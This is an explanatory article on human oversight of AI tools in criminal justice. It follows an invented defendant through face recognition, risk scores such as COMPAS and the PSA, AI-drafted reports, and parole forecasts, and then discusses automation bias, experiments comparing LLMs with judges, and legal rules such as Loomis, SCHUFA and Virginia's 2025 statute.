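# Human oversight of AI in criminal justice: AI as decision aid or decision maker, and the problem of automation complacency

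## Where AI enters a criminal case and what the human is asked to do

Police forces, courts and prison services use artificial intelligence (AI) to estimate how likely a person is to reoffend, to search photographs for a face and to draft documents. Human oversight means that an official with legal power over the decision, such as a detective, judge or parole board member, reviews the software's output and then decides. Almost every rule on the subject requires such a person. The requirement does little good if the official merely repeats the software's answer, and people tend to stop checking a machine that is usually right. The term for this habit, automation complacency, comes from earlier research on aviation.

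*An AI Taxonomy for Criminal Justice* (Warren, Ballard and Anderson, 2026), a survey by the US research institute RAND, found documented deployments of AI in policing, courts and prisons but little comprehensive data on how many agencies have adopted which tools. Following one case helps show where the tools are used.

### One defendant, from the camera to the parole board

Dennis Farrow, 27, is an invented defendant in an American city. Someone breaks into a pharmacy at night, and a camera over the counter records a face. A detective submits a still to a face recognition system, which compares it with a database of booking photographs and returns a candidate list, a ranking of the faces most similar to the one in the still. Police arrested Farrow for shoplifting years ago, and his photograph is third on the list. The detective investigates him and sends a patrol officer to bring him in.

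After an arrest, software can turn the audio from the officer's body camera into a draft narrative, which the officer edits and signs as the police report. The Council on Criminal Justice, a US policy organisation whose AI task force published a case study of these drafting tools, says police departments across the country are beginning to use them.

The next morning a judge must decide whether to release Farrow until trial. The file contains a risk score from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a widely used American instrument. The score is a number or category that estimates how likely he is to miss court or commit a new offence. A court later convicts him, and the sentencing judge reads a report that includes another risk score, from a commercial program named COMPAS.

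In prison, staff must choose a security level for Farrow, and a classification tool proposes one based on his record. The Council on Criminal Justice lists safety, conditions of confinement, access to services and preparation for release among the things that classification affects. Some months later, another program flags him as nearly eligible for work release and fills in the referral papers, a function Recidiviz advertises on its product page for *Dynamic Classification*. Finally, he comes up for parole, and the board sees a forecast of whether he will reoffend. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk tools in court, describes one such system at Pennsylvania's parole board. It uses a random forest, a machine learning method that combines the predictions of many decision trees.

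A person signs at every one of these points, but the outputs partly depend on one another. The arrest that followed the face match counts as a pending charge in the bail score, the drafted report can inform the sentencing report, and the conviction affects the prison classification. A parole board may therefore find four documents in agreement because they all rest on the same mistaken match. Warren and colleagues warn of such cascades from tools that label people as threats, where an early error can compound through later decisions.

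### Scores, matches and drafted text

The tools in Farrow's case produce scores, matches or drafted text, and the practical difference between them lies in what the reviewer can check.

The judge receives a risk score as a number or a word such as "high". The score forecasts something that has not happened, so no document in the file can confirm it, but the judge can check whether the record shows the right age and the right number of missed hearings. Later events may not show whether the forecast was right, because if the judge detains Farrow, nobody will learn whether he would have come to court. The formula behind the score produces a probability, and someone has to decide where each category begins. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi ask whether a 35 per cent chance of reoffending should count as high risk. They treat the answer as a value judgment, because a lower threshold catches more people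 who would reoffend and also more who would not. A judge who reads only the category adopts that earlier choice without seeing it.

A match concerns a fact that is already settled, whether Farrow was in the pharmacy, so the detective can look for corroboration. This means evidence that links Farrow to the crime without depending on the AI output, such as a fingerprint on the till or his phone's location records. Comparing the two photographs by eye is quicker but a much weaker check, because the software selected Farrow's photograph for its resemblance to the still, and he would look like the burglar even if he were innocent.

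When AI drafts a police report, the officer is in principle the person best placed to check it, because the officer was there and can replay the recording. But replaying forty minutes of audio to verify two pages uses up much of the time that the software saved, and a wrong sentence is easier to notice than a missing one. The prosecutor and the judge who read the report later have no memory of the arrest to compare it with. Generative AI, the kind that produces new text or images, also has uses beyond reports. The *Landscape Study of Generative Artificial Intelligence in the Criminal Justice System* (2025) describes uses ranging from transcription and translation to investigation and decision support. In investigation and decision support, the human reader may have witnessed nothing that the text describes.

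### What COMPAS is, and why a simple formula counts

COMPAS stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. The American company Northpointe, now called Equivant, created it in 1998 to help corrections staff plan rehabilitation, and courts later took it up for sentencing. Users have included New York, Wisconsin, California and Broward County in Florida. It has separate scales for misconduct before trial, for reoffending in general and for violent reoffending, and it draws on a person's criminal record as well as on circumstances such as work, schooling and drug use. Northpointe has published the outline of the violence scale, which is a weighted sum:

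violence score = −(w₁ × current age) − (w₂ × age at first arrest) + (w₃ × history of violence) + (w₄ × vocational and educational problems) + (w₅ × history of noncompliance)

Each w is a weight that reflects how strongly the item was associated with violent reoffending in the company's data. People who are older, or who were older at their first arrest, score lower. The company treats the details as a trade secret, so outsiders have had to reconstruct the program from its results. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that those reconstructions suggest a structure close to linear regression, the century-old technique of fitting a weighted sum to data.

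The PSA is simpler still, with only nine factors. Its developers appear to have derived the weights by logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the odds of a yes-or-no outcome, and then rounded them to whole numbers. In an invented example, if people who had missed one court date had 2.1 times the odds of missing another, that factor would earn 2 points. A clerk could add up the total by hand. The Level of Service Inventory-Revised (LSI-R), which probation services use around the world, came out of clinical psychology in the 1990s. Its designers chose the form of the calculation from theory and earlier research, whereas a machine learning system would have fitted it to data. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one working example of advanced machine learning in this field, Pennsylvania's random forest. They suggest that these tools use a few simple facts (age, record, employment),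 which leave little for complicated methods to discover, and that judges and agencies may distrust a model they cannot interpret.

Whether such formulas count as AI is still debated. Warren and colleagues include them partly because people regarded early risk tools as AI when they first appeared, and partly because their history shows how justice agencies adopt technology. The label matters very little for human oversight. Aviation researchers first studied complacency among crews working with autopilots and warning systems, most of which did not learn from data. A judge can defer to a sum of nine integers as readily as to a random forest, since both produce an official-looking number. An open formula helps the judge or defence counsel catch a clerical error, but they cannot work out from it how much weight the number should have.

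### Who signs, and whose judgment fixes the result

The judge who signs Farrow's detention order has formal authority over it, meaning that the law treats the decision as the judge's. Effective authority belongs to the decision maker, the person or system that determines the outcome, whoever signs the order. A decision aid is a tool whose output a human weighs with other evidence before deciding. The score is an aid if the judge reads the file, hears counsel and considers the score before detaining Farrow. But if the judge detains everyone marked "high" and releases everyone else, the score has become the decision maker, even though the paperwork may look the same.

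Warren and colleagues write that agencies present risk tools as advisory and leave formal authority with people, yet the outputs "often shape real-world judgments and outcomes". Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from the studies of judges so far that the tools have at most a modest effect on bail and sentencing. Both can be right, because a tool may determine the outcome in one courtroom and go unused in another.

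Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also use notation to show what a human reviewer could add. X stands for the recorded facts, such as age and prior arrests, and the tool's prediction is a function of those alone, f(X). The judge's own prediction is g(X, U, ε), where U covers relevant things that the data leave out, such as a defendant's remorse, and ε covers noise, such as the judge's fatigue or a defendant's demeanour that reveals nothing about risk. A judge who copies the score removes the noise but also loses the relevant information in U. Whether this improves the prediction depends on which has the larger effect, and that can't be assumed for a given court. The judge must also do more than predict, since the decision may properly take account of deterrence or retribution, on which a prediction has no bearing.

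The same notation gives a test of effective authority, which compares what the judge would decide alone with what the judge decides after seeing the score. If the two never differ, the judge is the decision maker, even if the score always matches the decision. A high rate of agreement between judge and tool therefore cannot show whether the judge defers to the tool unless we also know what the judge would have decided without it.

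Reviewers need practical support as well as authority. The three dozen officials, researchers and advocates who met for the Council on Criminal Justice's *The Implications of AI for Criminal Justice* (2024) called for work on how people and machines operate together, so that oversight would be "meaningful and reliable". From here on, meaningful human involvement means review by someone with the authority, information, time and competence to change the outcome. The officer with the drafted report has the information but may lack the time, and a bail judge with full authority may not know how the PSA turns a missed hearing into points.

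### How far the tool goes before a human acts

Engineers have long graded automation by how much it leaves to the operator. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) argued that automation changes human work as well as replacing some of it, so they gave designers a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far. According to a review of aviation automation by the US research organisation MITRE, they separated four functions: gathering information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. *Automation*, a 2003 chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard, lists ten levels, from a system that offers no help to one that acts alone, but five are enough for a criminal case.

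| Step | What the tool does | Where it appears in Farrow's case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Supplies or analyses information | COMPAS score in the sentencing report; parole forecast; bail score with no advice attached |
| 2 | Narrows the options to a few | Candidate list from the face search |
| 3 | Suggests one option | Proposed security level; bail score with a recommended outcome |
| 4 | Acts once a human approves | Drafted police report; pre-filled work release referral |
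| 5 | Acts unless a human stops it in time | None, as designed |

The bail score appears twice because it can be presented with or without a recommendation, and adding one moves it up the scale. For tasks with more uncertainty and risk, the FAA advises designers to go no further than step 3, where the system suggests a preferred option. If the official account of an arrest counts as a high-risk matter, an AI-drafted police report is one step above that limit.

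No tool is officially at step 5, but a tool can operate there in practice. Suppose the prison lets a proposed security level take effect at the end of the day unless a case manager changes it. The tool then acts by default, even though every policy document still describes it as advice. A heavy workload can push a step 4 tool in the same direction. *Beyond the Buzz*, published by the supplier Recidiviz, relays an assurance from Arizona's corrections director that with such tools the case manager "always makes the final call". That is a claim about formal authority, and it comes from a company that sells software. On Recidiviz's product page, an Arizona case manager praising a tool that tracks releases mentions a caseload of 133. With that many people to look after, a case manager can approve every referral while examining very few.

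### Names for the ways review goes wrong

Automation bias means giving an automated output more weight than its reliability warrants, either over other evidence or in place of it. A judge shows this bias by detaining Farrow on a middling score although his employer and his probation officer both give good reasons to expect him in court. Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its error rate warrants, usually because it has mostly been right. For example, an officer who found nothing wrong in forty drafted reports signs the forty-first without reading it. Researchers usually treated the two separately until *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reviewed the experiments on both and proposed that both result from how operators divide their attention.

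An error of commission means following a wrong output. The detective makes this error by arresting Farrow because he is on the candidate list, when the burglar was somebody else. An error of omission means missing something because the tool did not flag it. The real burglar has no booking photograph, so no search can return him, and the detective never looks beyond the list. In this example the two errors are one event, which is fairly common when a tool is used to identify a person.

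An override is a human decision that departs from the tool's output, such as a parole board releasing a prisoner the tool rated likely to reoffend. Overrides show that someone exercised judgment, but not that the judgment was good. The board may have known of a job offer and a stable home that were missing from the data, or it may simply have liked the prisoner's manner at the hearing. Both decisions would count the same in a tally of overrides.

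## Why people want AI to assist and not to decide guilt

A court found Farrow guilty of breaking into the pharmacy, and hardly anyone in criminal justice wants AI to make that decision instead. People disagree more about what AI may do short of deciding guilt, and about why a human should decide it if a machine could one day do so more accurately.

### What the public accepts

In the summer of 2026 a team led by researchers at Rutgers University surveyed 5,154 US adults about AI in hiring, loans, college admission, parole and priority for medical procedures. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 26 per cent would let AI assist with parole decisions, compared with 34 per cent for hiring. Fewer than one in ten would let it make the final decision without human supervision in any of the five areas. Between 45 and 54 per cent, depending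 on the area, wanted no AI in the decision at all. On parole, therefore, only a minority want AI to assist but not decide, and the largest group would exclude it altogether.

The respondents came from an online panel with demographic quotas, not a random sample, so small differences mean little. The figures cover only final decisions made by AI without human supervision, so they do not show how many people would accept an AI decision that an official could reverse.

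An earlier poll seems to point the other way. The Harris Poll's *Americans' Verdict*, a press release about a spring 2023 survey of 2,002 Americans, reported that nearly half would prefer an AI judge to a human one if they were in court. More than four in ten thought an AI judge more likely to give a fair sentence, and eight in ten thought the courts biased. The question probably explains much of the difference. Someone who must choose between a human judge and a machine, and who expects the human to be unfair, may pick the machine but still prefer a human judge who consults one. The release also deserves less weight because it promoted the pollster's own newsletter.

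Neither result concerns guilt. Parole decisions come after conviction and depend largely on a forecast, and we might expect people to tolerate software most easily for that kind of task. If only a quarter of Americans accept AI assistance in parole decisions, majority support for an AI verdict seems unlikely, but this is an inference.

### What police and lawyers say, and what they do

Judges have set a similar limit on AI in their own work. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, commented on a trial judge who had told the *Wall Street Journal* that he used AI as an aid in a case on Texas election law. *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026), a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, reproduces the passage, in which Judge Edith Jones quoted a senator's view that AI "must not be a substitute for legal judgment" and warned against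 letting the public think that judges outsource their work. Panellists at a Harvard Law School event agreed that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, should not make the final decision in a legal dispute, although several found them useful in legal practice.

The National Judicial College, which trains American judges, surveyed 369 of them. Sixty-five per cent considered AI useful for combating bias in decisions but thought it "should never completely replace a judge's discretion". Because that statement combines two opinions, the other 35 per cent may include judges who think AI is useless as well as any who would let it decide.

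People's stated views about AI do not reliably predict how they treat its advice. *Law Enforcement and Legal Professionals' Trust in Algorithms* (Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments run in late 2022 with 1,019 people who had worked in policing or law. Most were lawyers, paralegals or police officers, and fewer than 3 per cent had been judges. In the first experiment, participants read short profiles of real defendants from Broward County, Florida, and estimated how likely each was to commit another felony within two years. They then saw a second estimate, attributed at random to a survey of people like them, an experienced judge or an algorithm, and could revise their own. The second estimate was the same whichever source was named, so only the label could make a difference.

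The researchers measured how far each participant moved:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |advice − first estimate|

Suppose a paralegal puts a defendant's risk at 40 per cent, sees advice that puts it at 60 and settles on 50. She moved 10 of the 20 points towards the advice, so its weight is 10 ÷ 20, or 0.5. The weight would be 0 if she had ignored the advice and 1 if she had adopted it.

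Participants mostly trusted their own estimates, with 79 per cent giving the advice less than half the weight. But they gave about 6 per cent more weight to the algorithm than to the judge. A second measure, the distance between the final estimate and the advice, showed no significant difference between the two, so the safer conclusion is that professionals took the algorithm at least as seriously as they took an experienced judge. Many said otherwise when the researchers asked them to explain. One participant changed every estimate to match the algorithm's, then wrote that algorithms were not very reliable about human behaviour.

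In the second experiment, on warrants based on face recognition, participants relied on the algorithm more than on eyewitnesses or anonymous informants. In the third, on sentence length, they gave an algorithm about as much weight as they gave a judge, but less than a prosecutor or an experienced probation officer. Participants made these decisions on paper, with little information and no defendant in the room. Even so, a profession's stated preference for human judgment does not guarantee that its members will discount an algorithm.

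### Where consultations draw the line

Experts consulted on AI in criminal justice agree that people should stay in charge, but they disagree about which uses to allow. The Center for Justice Innovation, a New York organisation that works on court reform, held a working session in December 2024 with advocates, researchers and staff from companies including Microsoft, IBM and Amazon Web Services. *A Line in the Sand*, the policy brief by Adler, Antoine and Varshney that followed, urged a moratorium on any use of AI in criminal justice that would affect people's liberty or pose a substantial risk of harm. It would still allow software to summarise case notes, speed up intake or suggest services for a client. Read literally, the moratorium applies even when a human makes the final decision. It would cover a bail score that a judge merely considers, because the score can affect whether someone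 goes to jail.

The Law Commission of Ontario, the province's law reform agency, brought together 32 people in Toronto in August 2025, including judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers, police and human rights officials. *AI Evidence in Criminal Justice* (Fritsch, 2025), an account of the meeting, reports wide agreement that AI could help investigators, for example by picking out real victims among thousands of images of child sexual abuse. Participants were more doubtful about risk scores at bail, where hearings are fast and pressured and the threshold for evidence is lower. Fritsch warns against reading the summary as a consensus view. According to the commission's page on its October 2026 final report, participants in its wider consultations broadly agreed on the need for clear legal standards, meaningful oversight and safeguards.

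In *AI in our Justice System*, a report for the British law reform charity JUSTICE, Adams Bhatti (2025) asks anyone who introduces AI to show that it serves access to justice, fair and lawful decisions, or openness to scrutiny. Developers and officials would also have a duty to pause, redesign or stop if they found significant risks to human rights or the rule of law. A decision aid that leaves every decision to a judge might still not meet these requirements, for instance because nobody can examine how it works.

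Organisers choose whom to invite to consultations, so these meetings cannot show how many professionals hold a view. They do show that informed participants wanted more than for a human to make the decision.

### Whether an AI judge seems fair

*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) reports two experiments in which members of the public rated legal proceedings as fairer before a human judge than before an AI judge. The gap narrowed when the AI judge held a hearing or gave a decision that people could interpret. It also seemed to depend more on beliefs about the judge's accuracy and thoroughness than on beliefs about whether the judge would treat people with respect or let them speak.

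Perceived unfairness is therefore a weak reason to keep humans in charge. If people distrust an AI judge mainly because they expect it to be careless or wrong, good evidence of its accuracy could change their minds.

An explanation might also change people's views when it should not. University College Dublin's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* reports research in which explaining how the AI worked raised trust in AI-assisted rulings and reduced people's intention to appeal an unfavourable one. Fewer appeals are welcome if the rulings were right, but a defendant with good grounds to appeal is worse off if a reassuring explanation persuades him not to.

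### How reliable human judges are

Judges make mistakes and disagree with one another, and any argument for human judgment has to address this. The best-known evidence comes from bail decisions. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained a machine learning model on past cases in New York City, where the law required judges to consider only whether a defendant would return to court. They then simulated releasing defendants in order of predicted risk. With the same number of people in jail, failures to appear in court (the "crime" in the paper's headline figures) fell by up to 24.7 per cent. With no increase in failures to appear, jailing fell by up to 41.9 per cent.

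The researchers couldn't observe what jailed defendants would have done if released, so they used the outcomes of released defendants with similar records. This could mislead them if judges had jailed people for good reasons missing from the records, such as a threat made in court. As a check, they compared strict and lenient judges who handled similar mixes of cases. The outcomes of people whom lenient judges released showed what might have happened to defendants whom strict judges jailed. The advantage remained, though the largest percentages come from a simulation of the policy, not from a court that tried it.

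Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point to the study's findings that judges had particular trouble with high-risk defendants and that stricter judges did not concentrate their extra detentions on the riskiest people. The reviewers connect this with other research in which judges and jurors gave too much weight to striking but uninformative details.

A forecast that a defendant will appear in court is shown to be wrong if the defendant misses the date. A verdict is harder to check because there is seldom an independent record of who committed the crime. Researchers can more easily test whether a judge applies the law correctly, and experiments with LLMs have tested this.

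Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment by Spamann and Klöhn. A military officer had been convicted of aiding war crimes by supporting an allied army. The legal question was whether his support had to be "specifically directed" at the crimes. Half the judges received a precedent that did not require this, which favoured upholding the conviction, and half received one that did, which favoured reversing it. The experimenters also varied the defendant's character, which had no legal bearing on the question. In one version he regretted the violence of the war and later worked for reconciliation, while in the other he mocked the tribunal.

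GPT-4o followed the precedent more closely than the judges did and showed no significant response to the defendant's character. The difference was largest when the precedent favoured conviction but the defendant was sympathetic. GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 of these runs, whereas about 40 per cent of the judges did. Three of the 31 judges also wrote reasons that contradicted their decisions, which GPT-4o never did in 100 runs. However, the judges had only an hour, and the group was small.

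The trial judgment was also too long for the model, so it received a summary, which may have removed some of the subtle cues about character. When Posner and Saran reran the experiment on later models, several of which could read the full judgment, the results varied. The decisions of Google's Gemini 3 Pro followed precedent regardless of sympathy, while those of Meta's Llama 4 Scout were influenced by both. GPT-4.1 went against the precedent at one randomness setting and followed it at another. A court that replaced inconsistent judges with an LLM would therefore still have to choose a model and its settings, and that choice could change who goes to prison.

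In a second study, *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) asked GPT-5 which state's law should apply to a car accident, in a civil case that 61 federal judges had already decided. GPT-5 always gave the answer that the experiment treated as legally correct. This is strong evidence that a current LLM can apply a known rule to agreed facts more reliably than judges. Neither study required the model to decide whether a witness was lying, which is often the difficult part of deciding guilt.

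Posner and Saran are reluctant to call the AI a better judge. In the war crimes case, the model behaved much like 91 students who also took part, and they reason that hardly anyone thinks students judge better than professionals. This argument is weak because students may be worse than judges at running a trial or reading a witness and still be better at ignoring a fact that the law calls irrelevant. Resembling students on one task does not show how the model would compare with judges on others. Their more serious point is that nobody has an objective standard for deciding which group reached the better result, since lawyers disagree about how far judges should depart from rules.

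### A verdict condemns, and someone must answer for it

To find Farrow guilty is to state that he broke into the pharmacy and to blame him for it. Chakravarti, in *AI is showing up in court cases*, argues that only a human jury can grapple with the moral weight of that judgment. The reasoning is that a conviction is an act of blame on behalf of the community, and only a being that lives under moral standards and can understand a breach of them can blame anyone. On this view, software is not such a being, so it can estimate the probability that Farrow is guilty but cannot convict him in the full sense.

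Greater accuracy would not defeat this argument, because even a machine that was always right would lack the standing to blame. A different objection is that people make mistakes, and an innocent person gains nothing from the moral standing of the jury that wrongly convicts him. A more accurate machine could establish the facts, and a judge could then pronounce the blame. Courts already rely on machines for some facts, such as the alcohol level in a driver's breath.

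This division is a problem because a judge who blames Farrow claims to believe that he did it. If she believes it only because a system says so, and cannot assess the evidence herself, she is passing on the system's conclusion. A breath test measures one narrow fact, and the defence can ask when a technician last calibrated the device, whereas a finding that Farrow is guilty covers the whole case. The argument from condemnation therefore requires a person who has weighed the evidence, not just one who signs the verdict, but it allows AI to help find or organise that evidence.

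A related but separate reason is that people want someone to answer for the verdict. Courts use force against people, and those people are entitled to an official who can defend the decision and face consequences for making it badly. Posner made a version of this argument in an April 2026 lecture. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he wants "a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it" when a case could go either way. Accuracy is not at issue in such a case, because the law supports either result.

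Critics can reply that human accountability is often weak. American jurors usually give no reasons for a verdict, and people generally cannot sue a judge over a ruling. The officials who bought an AI system could answer for its overall record, perhaps more effectively than jurors answer for a verdict. But a legislator can defend a system's low error rate while knowing nothing about Farrow's case, and that is different from answering for what happened to him. So even if a machine were more accurate, there would still be reason to hold a person responsible for the decision, provided that the person had a real chance to decide otherwise and was not there mostly to take the blame.

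### Reasons that the accused can question

Accused people also need to know why a court decided against them, because otherwise they cannot show that it made a mistake. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) treats both a fair process and the quality of the reasoning as part of what makes a judgment legitimate. The paper accepts that AI might handle repetitive small claims, but it calls an appeal to a human judge an important safeguard and says that any process behind an AI output must be open to challenge.

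The case against an LLM judge then rests on the fact that the reasons a current model writes may not be what produced its decision. In his lecture, Posner listed this first among the obstacles to replacing judges. For example, in one test he and Saran told GPT-4o to decide the appeal as a legal realist, someone who thinks that judges should consider policy and morality as well as formal rules. The model upheld the conviction as before but wrote new policy reasons. A lawyer who refuted those reasons on appeal might not have addressed whatever determined the result.

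Human judges can also leave out what influenced their decisions. In the same experiment, the defendant's character influenced them, yet none mentioned sympathy in their written reasons. A defendant could have answered every stated reason without addressing the one that mattered. Simple software can be easier to question than a person, because a lawyer can recalculate a PSA score but not a judge's impression.

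This argument is strong against secret formulas and against LLMs whose explanations are unreliable. It would be much weaker against a system whose actual reasons people could inspect, and it doesn't favor human judges in general. Human courts do, however, have an established procedure for dealing with bad reasons, in which a higher court can examine the record, apply its own view of the law, and reverse the decision.

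### Individual judgment and mercy

Lawmakers cannot foresee every case, so a rule that works well for most defendants may be cruel to one. Defenders of human judgment want a decision maker who can notice this and depart from the rule. Posner and Saran give the example of New York's bail judges, some of whom considered public safety although the statute allowed them to consider only flight risk. One could say that these judges broke the law, or that they kept it from producing results the public would not have accepted.

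LLMs have not made such departures reliably. Posner and Saran told GPT-4o that real judges respond to sympathy and that it should take sympathy into account, but its decisions still showed no effect. It often mentioned the defendant's work for reconciliation but called it irrelevant. Sympathy did affect some later models' decisions, so the limit seems specific to particular models rather than permanent.

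The more troubling objection is that a judge who is free to show mercy is also free to show prejudice. The two can be hard to separate, as in the war crimes experiment, where the sympathetic defendant was a Croat and the unsympathetic one a Serb, so they differed in nationality as well as remorse. Some judges may have rewarded remorse, while others may have been influenced by their views about Serbs. We can't tell from their written reasons, because no judge mentioned the defendant's character.

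Mercy is a better reason for humans to decide sentences than for them to decide verdicts. A defendant who broke into a pharmacy because his mother needed medicine may deserve a lighter sentence, but his motive doesn't change whether he broke in. Juries sometimes acquit people they believe are guilty because they think the law is unjust, and anyone who values that power has a reason to keep verdicts with humans. In an ordinary dispute about what happened, individual judgment means paying attention to the particular evidence, which a sufficiently capable machine might also do.

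### Reasonable doubt as a state of mind

Criminal courts convict only when the evidence leaves no reasonable doubt. On one account, this standard describes a person's state of mind after honestly considering the evidence. A machine can output a 98 per cent probability of guilt, but it cannot meet the standard in that sense because it does not experience doubt.

A high probability of guilt is not enough to convict someone, though sceptics will say that the standard of proof is really a threshold, such as 98 per cent, and that a machine can apply it more consistently than juries, which may reach different verdicts on the same evidence. A standard example from the philosophy of evidence shows the problem. Suppose 100 prisoners are in a yard, 99 of them attack a guard and one walks away, and nobody can tell which. Each prisoner is 99 per cent likely to have taken part, but few people would convict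 one of them on that basis, because none of the evidence is about him in particular. A program that rated a defendant likely to be guilty because men with his record often are would make the same mistake.

The example rules out a certain type of evidence, but it does not show that a human must weigh the evidence. An AI could in principle ignore group statistics and consider only what connects Farrow to the pharmacy. Excluding that AI as well requires a further premise about understanding, which Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024) supplies in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*. He argues that even an AI that accurately predicted how a good judge would rule would be undesirable, because its prediction would come from correlations among things like patterns of syntax in legal texts, so it might reach the right answer without understanding why it was right.

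How much this matters depends on what people want from a court. If they worry only that shallow patterns will fail in unusual cases, better performance on those cases would resolve the concern. But no test score would be enough if people are owed judgment by someone who understands what they did. This claim is close to the argument from condemnation, and without it, the argument from reasonable doubt adds little to the case for a human verdict.

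### Why bail is different

At a bail hearing, the law still presumes Farrow innocent. Detaining him should not express blame, and no one has to be convinced beyond reasonable doubt that he committed the burglary. The arguments for a human decision that would most clearly hold even with a more accurate machine are therefore much weaker here, except that someone still needs to answer for the decision. Farrow also needs to be able to correct the facts behind a forecast, because he can lose his job or home after a few weeks in jail, whether or not a court later convicts him.

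Bail is also where the evidence against human judgment is strongest, because Kleinberg and colleagues could compare forecasts with what released defendants did. But New York asked its judges to answer only one question. Posner and Saran point out that most states require judges to weigh several factors, so a better forecast of one factor settles only part of the decision. The tools in use also may not perform as well as a model built for research. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a comparison in which the PSA's recommendations misclassified more people than judges did on their own. The PSA also wrongly marked more people as likely to reoffend, so a judge who followed it would have imposed cash bail more harshly than necessary.

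## How the law separates assisting from deciding

Most legal systems let officials consult software, so the rules mainly limit how much it may influence a decision. Some rules concern the weight a judge gave to a score, while others concern whether a human took part in the decision or how the manufacturer designed the product. The same decision can therefore be lawful under one rule and unlawful under another.

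### A risk score at sentencing

The leading American case, the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), concerned COMPAS. Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. His presentence report included COMPAS charts that rated him high risk on all three scales. The trial judge told Loomis that the assessment put him "at high risk to the community", ruled out probation and imposed consecutive sentences that included six years of confinement.

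Loomis argued that using the score violated due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure, because he could not examine the secret formula, the score described a group and not him, and it took gender into account. The court rejected all three arguments but limited how judges may use COMPAS. They may not use a score to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence is. They may consider it when deciding whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community, but not as "the determinative factor", and they must explain which other factors "independently support the sentence imposed". Every presentence report with a COMPAS score must include a warning to the judge that, among other things, the company keeps the formula secret and the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals.

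These limits are hard to apply together. A judge who concludes from the score that supervision would be unsafe has almost chosen prison. In a ProPublica article that Urban Milwaukee republished as *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*, the law professor Christopher Slobogin pointed out that a high score will still make a minimum sentence much less likely, other things being equal.

The Supreme Court of Wisconsin found that the COMPAS score had not determined Loomis's sentence, relying on the trial judge's later statement that the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without it. The court was right to ask whether the score changed the sentence, but its only evidence was the judge's own word, and a sincere judge can be wrong about how a number affected him. The judge also said that the score reinforced his view of Loomis's record, but COMPAS draws on that record, so the score partly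 repeated it.

Two justices agreed with the result but wrote separately. Chief Justice Roggensack said that a judge may "consider" COMPAS but may not "rely" on it, meaning depend on it. An appeal court can't easily tell the two apart, since the difference lies in the judge's mind. Justice Abrahamson wanted judges to discuss on the record the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance to the defendant, which would be easier to check. She added that lawyers for both sides could answer few of the court's questions about how COMPAS works. The court had nevertheless refused a brief from Northpointe, the company that made it.

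### Decisions "based solely" on automated processing

European data protection law distinguishes decisions made solely by a machine from those in which a human took part. The Law Enforcement Directive of 2016 governs how police, prosecutors and prisons in the European Union (EU) handle personal data. Its Article 11 covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have an adverse legal effect on someone or significantly affect them. Member states must prohibit these decisions unless a law authorises them and provides safeguards, including at least a right to human intervention, so a parliament can permit fully automated decisions. If "solely" is read literally, an officer's click to approve a decision would be enough to take it outside Article 11.

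In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice rejected a similarly literal reading of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applies to most other uses of personal data. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated scores that banks consulted before granting loans. It argued that it only supplied a number and the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on the score. A German court had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. The judges were also concerned about a gap in protection. The applicant could not learn from the bank how the agency had reached the score, and the agency would not have to explain it if it had made no decision. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, conclude that a decision can count as automated even when the person responsible has real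 power to decide differently.

The GDPR does not cover police work on crime, so SCHUFA does not settle what Article 11 means. But both laws use the phrase "based solely on automated processing", and a court could reasonably read it the same way in each. If it did, a prison that nearly always adopted the software's proposed security level would be making automated decisions, even if a case manager signed each one. One difference is that a police force or prison may both run the software and act on the result, so there may be no gap between two organisations.

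Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics. The Act does not define meaningful involvement, although ministers may make regulations on it for particular kinds of case.

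This definition makes it harder for a police force to escape the rules by having someone sign off on the software's decision, but the same Act relaxed the rules. Previously, British police could make a significant decision by software alone only if the law required or authorised it. Now they generally may, provided that they inform the person affected and allow them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. For decisions that use sensitive data, including biometric data that identifies someone, police still need explicit consent or legal authority. Police can withhold the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, but a human must then meaningfully reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable.

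### Reserving the decision for an official

A 2025 Virginia statute requires the judicial officer or other person responsible to make all decisions about pretrial detention and release, prosecution, adjudication, sentencing, probation, parole, correctional supervision and rehabilitation. It forbids making any of these decisions "without the involvement of a human decision-maker". Defendants can challenge an AI tool's recommendation in any way the law already permits.

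The list does not include investigation or arrest. If Farrow lived in Virginia, the statute would apply to his bail hearing but not to the face search that led police to him. The statute also does not define "involvement", so a magistrate who glanced at a recommendation and signed the order could claim to have been involved.

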